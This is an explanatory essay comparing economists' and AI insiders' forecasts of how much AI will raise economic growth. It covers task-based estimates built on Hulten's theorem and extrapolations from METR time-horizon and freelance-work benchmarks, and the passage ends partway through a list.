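# Why economists and AI researchers disagree about transformative AI

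## What do economists and AI researchers predict?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much AI will raise economic growth over the next ten to fifteen years. The US economy now grows by about 2 percent a year. Most economists who have estimated AI's effect expect it to add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to that rate. AI insiders, meaning people who work at AI companies or in research groups close to them, have mostly predicted total growth of between 3 and 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, output would grow as much in three years as it now does in forty.

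The economist Tom Cunningham, in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), set fourteen of these forecasts side by side. The lowest, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, adds 0.07 points a year. The highest comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and has the world economy growing by 30 percent a year. US output is just over $30 trillion today. Ten years of ordinary growth plus Acemoglu's addition would take it to about $37 trillion, and ten years at 30 percent would take it past $400 trillion. (AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the gap by 2035 near a quadrillion dollars, which is more than double what this compounding yields.)

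Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, follow Holden Karnofsky in defining transformative AI mainly as AI that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. They also give a purely economic marker, growth in real output of at least 30 percent a year, which is roughly ten times the average of the industrial age. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same threshold to define "explosive growth" in gross world product, the combined output of all countries.

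### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, as the economist Anton Korinek explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so TFP growth is the part of economic growth that doesn't come from adding workers or machines.

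| Forecast | Date | Measure | Place | Yearly figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | TFP | US | adds at most 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | productivity and GDP | US | adds 0.15 points |
| Bergeaud and colleagues, for the European Central Bank | March 2025 | TFP | euro area | adds about 0.3 points |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief, for the OECD | December 2024 | TFP | US | adds 0.25 to 0.6 points |
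| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | labour productivity | US | adds just under 1.5 points |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | productivity and output | US | adds about 2.8 points |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | output, if machines can do all work within 20 years | model economy | grows by 18 percent in total |
| Epoch AI | March 2025 | gross world product | world | grows by 30 percent in total by 2035 |

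All eight rows come from Cunningham, but they are not fully comparable because they use different measures. The same technology raises TFP by less than it raises labour productivity or GDP, because a rise in TFP makes new machines more profitable, so firms buy more of them and output rises further. The OECD's economists convert their estimate of 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP into 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity. Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity, and in their model GDP was almost 30 percent higher after a decade, or about 2.5 points a year.

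Little of the gap arises because Acemoglu estimates TFP while Goldman Sachs estimates labour productivity. The French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get labour productivity gains. This conversion raises Acemoglu's 0.07 to roughly 0.1, still about a fourteenth of the Goldman Sachs figure.

The forecasts also start from different dates. Goldman Sachs counts its ten years from the point at which businesses have widely adopted generative AI, whereas the Penn Wharton group (at the University of Pennsylvania) uses calendar years and ends its first period in 2035. The two largest figures are total growth rates, although Cunningham lists them as growth on top of the usual rate. This error makes little difference to the 30 percent forecast, but it matters a good deal more for an insider's forecast of 3 to 5 percent, because most of the 3 percent is growth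 that would have happened anyway.

### One-time gains and lasting ones

Some inventions raise output per hour without permanently raising its growth rate, which economists call a level effect. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example. Productivity grows faster while people are installing bulbs. Once the market is full, output per hour stays higher than it would have been, but its growth rate falls back to where it was. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate, which AI might produce if it permanently sped up research.

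In the Penn Wharton projection, AI raises the level of GDP but has almost no lasting effect on its growth rate. GDP is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 than it would be without AI, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then shrinks.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's 2023 forecast includes both a one-time rise in the level of output and a lasting increase in its growth rate. They assume that AI makes people who do cognitive work 30 percent more productive, and that such work accounts for about 60 percent of the value the economy produces. Multiplying the two gives an 18 percent rise in output, spread over ten years. They also add one percentage point to growth every year for faster innovation. Output then nearly doubles in twenty years, compared with a rise of about a third in their baseline. But over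 a single decade, the one-time rise alone adds 1.7 points to annual growth, so readers can't tell from a ten-year forecast which kind of gain its author expects.

### What a growth rate adds up to

Most people have poor intuition for how growth rates compound. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas suggest first estimating how much richer the country will be in fifteen years, then working out the yearly growth rate needed to get there.

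| Yearly growth | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 3.5 percent | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 percent | 2 times | 4 times |
| 16.6 percent | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30 percent | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

The 3.5 percent row roughly matches present growth plus the increase Goldman Sachs predicts. A country needs only 4.7 percent annual growth to become twice as rich in fifteen years, though such a change sounds revolutionary. Moll and Imas also point out that growth will not jump overnight, and that after a slow start it must be faster later to reach the same level. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling income by year fifteen requires about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise requires about 25 percent.

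### What AI insiders have said

In May 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted economic growth of 3 to 5 percent in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen (Conversations with Tyler, *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, Ep. 242). He said his forecast was well below the 20 to 30 percent predicted by others in the field because the physical world resists digital change. His forecast is 1 to 3 percentage points above a 2 percent baseline, which overlaps with the upper end of what economists expect.

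Others predict much faster growth, and Moll and Imas collect several examples. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, has written that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, though the phrase doesn't specify how long each doubling would take.

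Some of the largest figures in circulation are results under particular assumptions, not forecasts. Epoch AI's 30 percent is the output of a model under its default settings. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, said he did not personally predict such a rate for US growth over the next ten years and that his own timelines for it were longer. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is likewise the result if machines become able to do all work within twenty years, however likely or unlikely that is.

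In October 2026, Clark told the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that AI could raise US output to $44 trillion by 2030. Reuters, in *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026), described this figure as the forecast of an internal Anthropic model, but it matches the most extreme of three scenarios that Anthropic had published the month before. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* gives $44.4 trillion for the extreme scenario and $36.3 trillion for the middle one.

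*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a 2026 working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, states that its three scenarios "are not predictions" and assigns no probability to any of them. In these scenarios, GDP in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and in the extreme case it is by then growing at 15 percent a year. Korinek, Jones and colleagues chose the scenarios to span the published literature. The smallest effect is close to the estimates of Acemoglu and the OECD, the middle one is close to that of Goldman Sachs, and the largest is close to the results of models that assume AI can do almost anything a person can.

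### People who do not fit their camp

Korinek, an academic economist at the University of Virginia, has put his name to forecasts of 2.8 points and 18 percent, and to all three Anthropic scenarios. His numbers could not be guessed from his profession. Moll and Imas, also economists, wrote their essay to argue against double-digit growth, but they think annual growth of 4 to 5 percent is a reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years. That is 2 to 3 points above the present rate of about 2 percent, a larger increase than either the OECD or Goldman Sachs expects. They have also bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033.

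Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, by contrast does not expect AI to change the trend in GDP growth. In October 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI is an extension of computing, and that an AI able to do his own job would still mean "business as usual". He argued that people have been automating work for hundreds of years, and that the steady growth of GDP already includes all that automation. He had looked for AI's effect in the GDP figures, expecting to see a rise. The podcast's heading for this part is "AGI will blend into 2% GDP growth", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Karpathy does not doubt that such systems will come, and he expects a world with superintelligent machines to look "extremely foreign".

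The best-known insiders' views are also unrepresentative of their colleagues' views. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median employee of an AI company expects US growth of 2.5 percent, the same as the median academic economist.

### From what AI can do to what the economy produces

Every forecast here, high or low, combines assumptions about what AI will be able to do, how much people and firms will use it, and how that use will affect output. Suppose that contract review accounts for 1 percent of all the work in an economy, that AI learns to do it well, that firms hand over half of it, and that each review it does costs 30 percent less. The economy's costs then fall by 1 percent times one half times 30 percent, or 0.15 percent. Because the assumptions are multiplied together, a forecaster who doubts any one of them will predict a smaller effect.

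Korinek and colleagues build their scenarios from nearly the same inputs: the share of tasks that AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, and the gain on each. They add another input for whether AI replaces workers or assists them. Aghion and Bunel use the same formula as Acemoglu, but their results differ greatly because they make different assumptions, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. Acemoglu estimates 0.07 percentage points of TFP growth a year, while Aghion and Bunel's median estimate is 0.68.

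Economists and AI researchers disagree even about how much work AI could do. Karpathy guessed that 10 to 20 percent of the economy is pure knowledge work that a person can do from home. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek put cognitive work at about 60 percent, using a broader category that includes cognitive work done in hospitals and classrooms. The choice of category alone can change a forecast by a factor of three or more.

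There is some current data on AI use and its effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026), found that adoption was growing rapidly, that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, and that the effect on productivity so far looked small. It is much harder to predict how a given amount of use will affect later output. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a model in which growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI does 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Few of the economists in Cunningham's table would expect such fast growth, even if AI did 30 percent of those tasks.

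If AI does research, it can also produce ideas that raise output further and improve AI itself, and much of the case for explosive growth depends on how strong this feedback is. Korinek and colleagues estimate that faster research adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because research still has to wait for physical work. However, they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and they think their estimate is probably too low.

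People's priors help show where they disagree. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing the evidence at hand. Davidson describes two historical records that could be used to set one. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while the growth of world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000. Someone who starts from the shorter record will find 30 percent growth far-fetched, more so than someone who starts from the longer one, even before either has looked at any AI system.

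A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger dispute. How capable AI will become is a crux for people who expect little growth because they expect AI to be weak. Moll and Imas, however, call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and believe that an explosion in its capabilities has already begun. Another record-breaking model would not change their forecast much, because they doubt that the rest of the economy can turn such capabilities into output fast enough.

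## How do task-based models arrive at small numbers?

Most of the low forecasts come from one method. Economists who use it treat production as a list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history, and estimate how many of them AI will make cheaper and by how much. AI can lower the cost of a task by helping the person who does it (augmentation) or by doing it without the person (automation).

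To get from cheaper tasks to a richer economy, they use Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that a country spends $100 on all its tasks, including $5 on bookkeeping, and that AI makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. The country can now produce everything it produced before for $99, so the same labour and capital can produce about 1 percent more. In general:

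TFP gain ≈ share of the economy's costs that AI affects × average cost saving on that share

For many tasks at once, the formula is Δ ln TFP ≈ Σ ωᵢaᵢ, where ωᵢ is task i's share of total spending, aᵢ is the proportional fall in that task's cost, and Σ means adding up over all tasks.

By this arithmetic, a task that accounts for 1 percent of costs can add only about 1 percent to output, even if AI does it for free. Korinek and colleagues point out that automating a task and augmenting the worker who does it have the same effect on TFP if they cut the task's cost by the same amount. But when a firm automates a task, all the pay workers received for it goes to the owners of machines instead, even if the firm saves very little. AI could therefore displace many workers while adding almost nothing to growth, which Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call "so-so automation".

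Hulten's theorem is accurate for small changes in an economy with efficient markets. It holds each task's share of spending fixed, but those shares shift when some tasks become much cheaper than others. The resulting error is small for the forecasts here. In the most extreme of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the simple formula gives a TFP gain of 14.4 percent by 2030 and their full model gives 13.4 percent, according to the MIT Stone Center. The small forecasts result from the numbers that economists put into the formula.

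### Acemoglu's estimate

Many forecasters took up the formula after Acemoglu applied it to recent advances in AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), which he first circulated in April 2024. He took the calculation's four inputs from research published in 2023 and early 2024.

Acemoglu begins with the share of tasks that economists call exposed, meaning that AI could affect them at all. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues estimated which tasks a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could speed up significantly, either by taking them over or by assisting with them. Such tasks make up 19.9 percent of GDP, which Acemoglu rounds to 20.

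A firm won't use AI for a task if the system costs more than it saves. The best evidence on this came from Svanberg and colleagues, who in 2024 studied computer vision (software that interprets images) because they could model its costs in detail. At the prices of the time, US firms would have gained from using AI in only 23 percent of the vision tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies this percentage to every kind of exposed task. Since 20 percent of all tasks are exposed, he multiplies 20 percent by 23 percent and concludes that AI will affect 4.6 percent of all tasks within ten years.

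He puts the saving on each of these tasks at 27 percent, the average of the gains found in two experiments from 2023. Noy and Zhang found a gain of 40 percent among professionals who used ChatGPT for typical tasks in their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gain of 14 percent among customer-service workers who had an AI assistant to suggest replies.

These are savings in labour, and labour is only part of what a task costs. A support centre still has to pay for its offices and computers. In the 2024 draft, Acemoglu put labour's share of the cost of exposed tasks at 57 percent. The whole calculation is then:

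0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0071

TFP rises by 0.71 percent over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The later version uses a labour share of 53.5 percent, which lowers the total to 0.66 percent, still about 0.07 points a year. At today's US output, a gain of 0.66 percent is worth about $200 billion a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is too high. The experiments measured tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he expects some of the later gains to come from harder ones, in which a good decision depends on many details of the situation. He expects AI to save less on those, which brings his estimate below 0.53 percent. For the formula to give that result, the average saving has to fall from 27 percent to between 20 and 22 percent, depending on the labour share used. "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," he said, in a remark that Cunningham quotes,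 though he called it disappointing compared with what people in the industry had promised.

### The same formula with larger inputs

Two months after Acemoglu's draft appeared, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, repeated the calculation with their own reading of the research. They kept his labour share of 57 percent and changed everything else:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

This is a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The MIT Stone Center compares the two groups of inputs, using the later version of Acemoglu's paper.

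| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20 percent | 60 percent | 3.0 |
| Share of those that are profitable to automate | 23 percent | 50 percent | 2.2 |
| Average labour cost saving | 27 percent | 40 percent | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of cost | 53.5 percent | 57 percent | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 percent | 6.8 percent | about 10 |

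The share of exposed tasks accounts for nearly half of the tenfold gap between the two estimates, the profitable share for a third, and the saving for about a sixth. Because the inputs multiply, these contributions are calculated from the logarithms of the ratios between them. If Acemoglu had used 60 percent for exposure and changed nothing else, his total would have been 2 percent over the decade, or 0.2 points a year.

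Estimates of exposure differ in large part because researchers define it differently. Eloundou and colleagues looked at individual tasks, as did Gmyrek and colleagues, who estimated exposure in rich countries at 18.5 percent. Aghion and Bunel instead use a 2023 study by Pizzinelli and colleagues, who looked at the abilities that work requires and estimated exposure at about 60 percent for the United States and 68 percent for the United Kingdom. These are shares of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the shares of GDP are similar.

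A broader definition probably includes many tasks that AI helps with only a little. Yet Aghion and Bunel apply a 40 percent saving to all of them, a figure that comes from programmers, analysts and support staff, whose work suits AI unusually well. If the additional tasks yield smaller savings, 0.68 points is too high.

Aghion and Bunel have a stronger case against the profitable share, which is the hardest of Acemoglu's four inputs to defend. His figure of 23 percent depends on what AI cost at the time of the study, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI will get no cheaper for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues had also estimated how the share would grow if costs fell. Aghion and Bunel assume that costs fall by 22 percent a year, the rate at which Besiroglu and Hobbhahn found that computing had been getting cheaper. About 50 percent of the exposed tasks would then be profitable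 after ten years. If costs halved every year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Aghion and Bunel also doubt that the 23 percent figure, which comes from computer vision, holds for language models.

The higher saving comes from two changes. Peng and colleagues found a gain of 56 percent among programmers. Acemoglu had left out their study because its task was too narrow to represent a job, but Aghion and Bunel include it. They also use a gain of 25 percent instead of 14 percent for the customer-service workers, arguing that 14 percent was the gain in the first month and that it rose to about 25 percent within three months. The average of 56, 40 and 25 is 40. With the second change alone, Acemoglu's average would be 32.5 percent and his total 0.8 percent.

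Aghion and Bunel's estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. The low end is nearly the same as Acemoglu's result. The high end combines the 68 percent exposure measured for the United Kingdom with costs that halve every year. Forecasters using studies published between 2022 and 2024 can therefore get answers that differ by a factor of almost twenty without making an arithmetic error.

They also made an estimate from history. When Europe electrified in the 1920s, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year. When US firms adopted computers and the internet between 1996 and 2007, it rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent. If AI had a similar effect, it would add between 0.8 and 1.3 points a year while firms were adopting it. Their 0.68 points of TFP convert to about 1 point of labour productivity, near the middle of that range. This agreement only weakly supports their inputs,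 because the historical comparison assumes that AI will matter as much as electricity or computers did.

### The OECD and Penn Wharton versions

Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, make the calculation industry by industry. In *Miracle or Myth* (2024), Filippucci, Gal and Schief assume that AI cuts the cost of a task by 30 percent, close to Acemoglu's figure, and combine this with estimates of exposure and likely adoption in each industry. They then allow for links between industries. If accounting becomes cheaper, so does everything made by firms that buy accounting, which increases the total gain. But industries that AI barely improves may come to take up a larger share of spending, which would reduce the gain. Their resulting range is 0.25 to 0.6 points a year for the United States.

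They have since extended the method to other countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* covers slow, medium and fast adoption. It gives an increase in labour productivity growth of 0.4 to 1.3 points in countries with large finance and technology industries, such as the United States and Britain, and 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan. A newer version for 65 US industries, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), puts the possible gain at up to 0.9 points of TFP growth a year. The top of their US range has risen by half in two years.

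The Penn Wharton researchers make assumptions closer to Acemoglu's. They estimate that generative AI could substantially affect 40 percent of GDP, and they apply the same 23 percent figure from computer vision, which means AI changes about a tenth of the economy. They estimate that firms using AI save about 25 percent of labour costs now and will save 40 percent some decades from now. They project slow adoption, with 40 to 50 percent of workers using AI by the end of the first decade. They count twice as much of the economy as exposed as Acemoglu does, and their forecast of 0.15 percentage points a year is also about twice his.

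Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund started from Acemoglu's 19.9, 23 and 27 percent and estimated a total gain for Europe of about 1 percent, not far above his total for the United States. But they spread the gain over five years instead of ten, so their yearly figure is 0.2 percentage points, nearly three times his. Hulten's theorem gives only the total gain, so the forecaster has to decide separately how long it will take, and halving the time doubles the yearly figure.

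### What the calculation leaves out

The formula measures how much AI lowers the cost of existing tasks. If AI helps a company design a drug that nobody could have made before, the formula misses the benefit because it isn't a saving on an existing task. The Penn Wharton researchers warn that their projection omits new products and improvements in quality. It also omits new tasks for people, which in the past have often followed automation.

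Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound because it leaves out AI's effect on research, which could raise growth permanently. They also name an omission that could make the estimate too high. A few large companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs, and may keep out new competitors. Aghion and Bunel think something similar happened with the internet, when the largest technology companies first helped productivity grow and later discouraged new firms from entering.

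Acemoglu doubts that new tasks are a pure gain, because some of the tasks AI creates may have what he calls "negative social value". This is a reason to separate welfare from output, but a weaker reason to leave new tasks out of a GDP forecast, since GDP includes whatever people pay for, good or bad.

The 27 and 40 percent savings also come from experiments that date from 2023 or before, when workers mostly used AI to draft text, suggest replies or complete code. AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, came later. According to MIT News, Acemoglu acknowledged to The Washington Post that there had been "an acceleration" in late 2025 and early 2026, and that agents were much better at coding and other simple cognitive tasks.

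### Acemoglu's position since 2024

This advance has hardly changed Acemoglu's forecast. In April 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that he did not expect widespread automation in the next few years. In May, according to Digital Today, he said his view had not changed much in two years and pointed out that studies had yet to find a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs. In June, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported his estimate of a roughly 0.55 percent gain in TFP over the decade, close to his 2024 figure for a mix of easy and hard tasks.

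Acemoglu gave his reasons in a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He argues that AI is still far from reliable and general enough to automate whole jobs, and that its impressive results in programming and radiology come from laboratory conditions, where the context is clear. He also argues that firms have to reorganise before they can benefit from any complicated technology, and that they do this gradually. His example is speech recognition. In 1997 Dragon NaturallySpeaking could already transcribe speech with 95 percent accuracy, but consumers got little from the technology for the next two decades because of a corporate takeover, products aimed at the wrong market and compatibility problems.

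He expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely within ten years. This is very near the 4.6 percent in his paper, but that number depended on the price of computer vision, and falling prices undermine it. He now argues from slow reorganisation, which would keep the number low even if AI were free. The speech-recognition case shows that such delays can happen, but one product with an unlucky commercial history can't show how long they usually last. Electricity is a better-documented example. Factories gained little from it for about thirty years, until their owners replaced the single central drive shaft with a separate motor for each machine. Aghion and Bunel also use this example but draw the opposite conclusion about the present. They date modern machine learning to the 1990s, so a thirty-year delay would mean that its effects are about to arrive.

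Acemoglu also wrote in October 2026 that there was "no doubt" about the newest systems' "impressive capabilities", but that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence, as Gans reported in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). He defines intelligence as general-purpose and well adapted to its surroundings. A system without those qualities could keep improving at coding and still be hard to use in most jobs, which would keep the exposed share low.

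### The result with newer inputs

Korinek and colleagues chose their inputs in September 2026, based on current AI. In their extreme scenario, AI affects 50 percent of tasks, people use it for 60 percent of the work within those tasks, and it cuts the cost of that work by about 55 percent. These inputs are defined a little differently from Acemoglu's and have no probability attached, so they are better suited to testing his result than to replacing it. The table shows his calculation step by step with these inputs, keeping his labour share of 53.5 percent and his ten-year period.

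| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 0.66 percent | 0.07 |
| Exposed share raised from 20 to 50 percent | 1.7 percent | 0.17 |
| Saving raised from 27 to 55 percent | 1.4 percent | 0.14 |
| Both of these | 3.4 percent | 0.34 |
| Both, with the profitable share also raised from 23 to 60 percent | 8.8 percent | 0.88 |

If firms still use AI for less than a quarter of the work it could do, making it much more capable raises its predicted effect on growth to only about a third of a percentage point a year. Acemoglu could therefore concede a lot about what AI can do and still predict a small effect, but he couldn't concede as much about how widely firms will use it.

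Usage data point to a larger effect. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic's Economic Index applies the same framework to records of how people use Claude, the company's AI system, and estimates an increase in productivity growth of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. These records are newer than the 2023 experiments and cover many more kinds of work. But people use Claude for tasks they expect it to do well, so the savings on those tasks are probably larger than they would be on other tasks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a high number.

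Timing explains much of the remaining gap with the higher forecasts. The MIT Stone Center converts the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues into yearly TFP gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points. The highest is more than twice the 0.88 in the table, although both calculations make the same extreme assumptions about exposure, use and savings. Korinek and colleagues use a somewhat larger labour share and measure savings on a logarithmic scale, which gives large savings more weight. But their scenario also fits the whole gain into six years.

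## How do AI researchers forecast from capability trends?

Most task-based forecasts take AI's abilities at one date and estimate their economic value. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, objects that Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's both effectively assume AI will not improve. Many AI researchers instead start with how AI has been improving. They choose a measure of what AI can do, plot the scores of successive systems by release date, fit a line and extend it. Then they argue about what a system with the projected score could do in the economy.

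The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025) introduced the measure and estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

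### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.

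An AI system then attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. In March 2026 METR (2026) examined its own modelling choices and set out the curve it fits to these results, which can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system succeeds on 67 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 33 percent of four-hour tasks. METR fits h and β to each system's record, giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another.

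The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80 percent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon when β is 1. In practice it has been less than a quarter. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes.

These horizons measure how difficult a task an AI agent can manage, not how long the agent spends working. When agents finish a task, they are usually several times faster than a person.

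By early 2026 the best systems could do most of METR's roughly 230 tasks, which made their horizons hard to estimate precisely. In January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Without the tasks METR had made public, the estimate would have been about 7 hours.

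*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) therefore used new, harder tasks. It found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the online forum LessWrong in November 2026, reanalysed METR's data to allow for people who failed at tasks and for the wide variation in how long the others took. It found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time its harder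 tasks. In that case, the long tasks would be harder than their recorded times suggest, and the doubling time would change.

### Extending the trend

To extend the trend, a forecaster divides the number of months ahead by the doubling time to get the number of doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year contains 12 / 3.6 = 3.33 doublings. These multiply the horizon by 2^3.33, or about 10, so a horizon of 27 hours grows to about 272 hours. The table also shows the result with a doubling time of seven months, which METR originally found for the years from 2019.

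| Doubling time | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 27 hours | 27 × 2^3.33 ≈ 272 hours | 27 × 2^6.67 ≈ 2,740 hours |
| 7 months | 27 hours | 27 × 2^1.71 ≈ 89 hours | 27 × 2^3.43 ≈ 291 hours |

In working time, 272 hours is about seven weeks and 2,740 hours is about sixteen months. At the slower rate, AI takes two years to get roughly as far as it would in one year at the faster rate. After two years, the two forecasts differ more than ninefold.

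An error in the starting point changes the forecast much less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon today is 12 hours instead of 27, which is about the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found, every later milestone arrives some four months later than forecast. Forecasters can therefore tolerate great uncertainty about the present horizon, but they argue at length over whether the doubling time is four months or seven.

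The data cannot show whether the trend will continue. METR found that an exponential curve (steady doubling) fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. It has not fitted an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and later levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. Until a slowdown appears, tiny changes in the data would greatly change the estimate of where the curve levels off.

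The trend could slow down or speed up. AI companies have been using a growing share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. That share cannot grow forever, so some of the recent speed may be temporary. But AI now does part of the research that improves AI, which could shorten the doubling time further.

### Paid freelance work

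A time horizon in software may be a poor guide to other kinds of work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. An AI's score is the share of projects on which human judges rate its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

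The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its new Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A program can usually check the answers to METR's software tasks, but not the quality of a freelance project. An animation, for example, can meet every written requirement and still look bad. The agent has to interpret a client's brief, work with drawings, video or sound as well as text, and deliver a finished product that a paying customer would accept. The index also covers occupations in which AI companies have had less practice than in programming, so it is a better test of whether progress in software carries over to other work.

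So far it seems to. A score with a ceiling of 100 percent can't double forever, but the odds of success (successes divided by failures) have no ceiling. They rose from about 0.026 to 0.70, or 27-fold, in little more than a year. On METR's curve with β equal to 1, the odds rise in proportion to the horizon, so this increase corresponds to a horizon that doubles in less than three months. However, two scores are weak evidence of a trend, and developers had a year to train their systems for this kind of work.

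Freelance projects are still easier to hand over to AI than most office work, because the client has already written down what they want. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### From doing the task to doing the job

A long horizon adds nothing to output until somebody uses the system. The argument that gets from the trend to rapid growth runs roughly as follows:

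1. AI can complete software tasks that take a person weeks or months.
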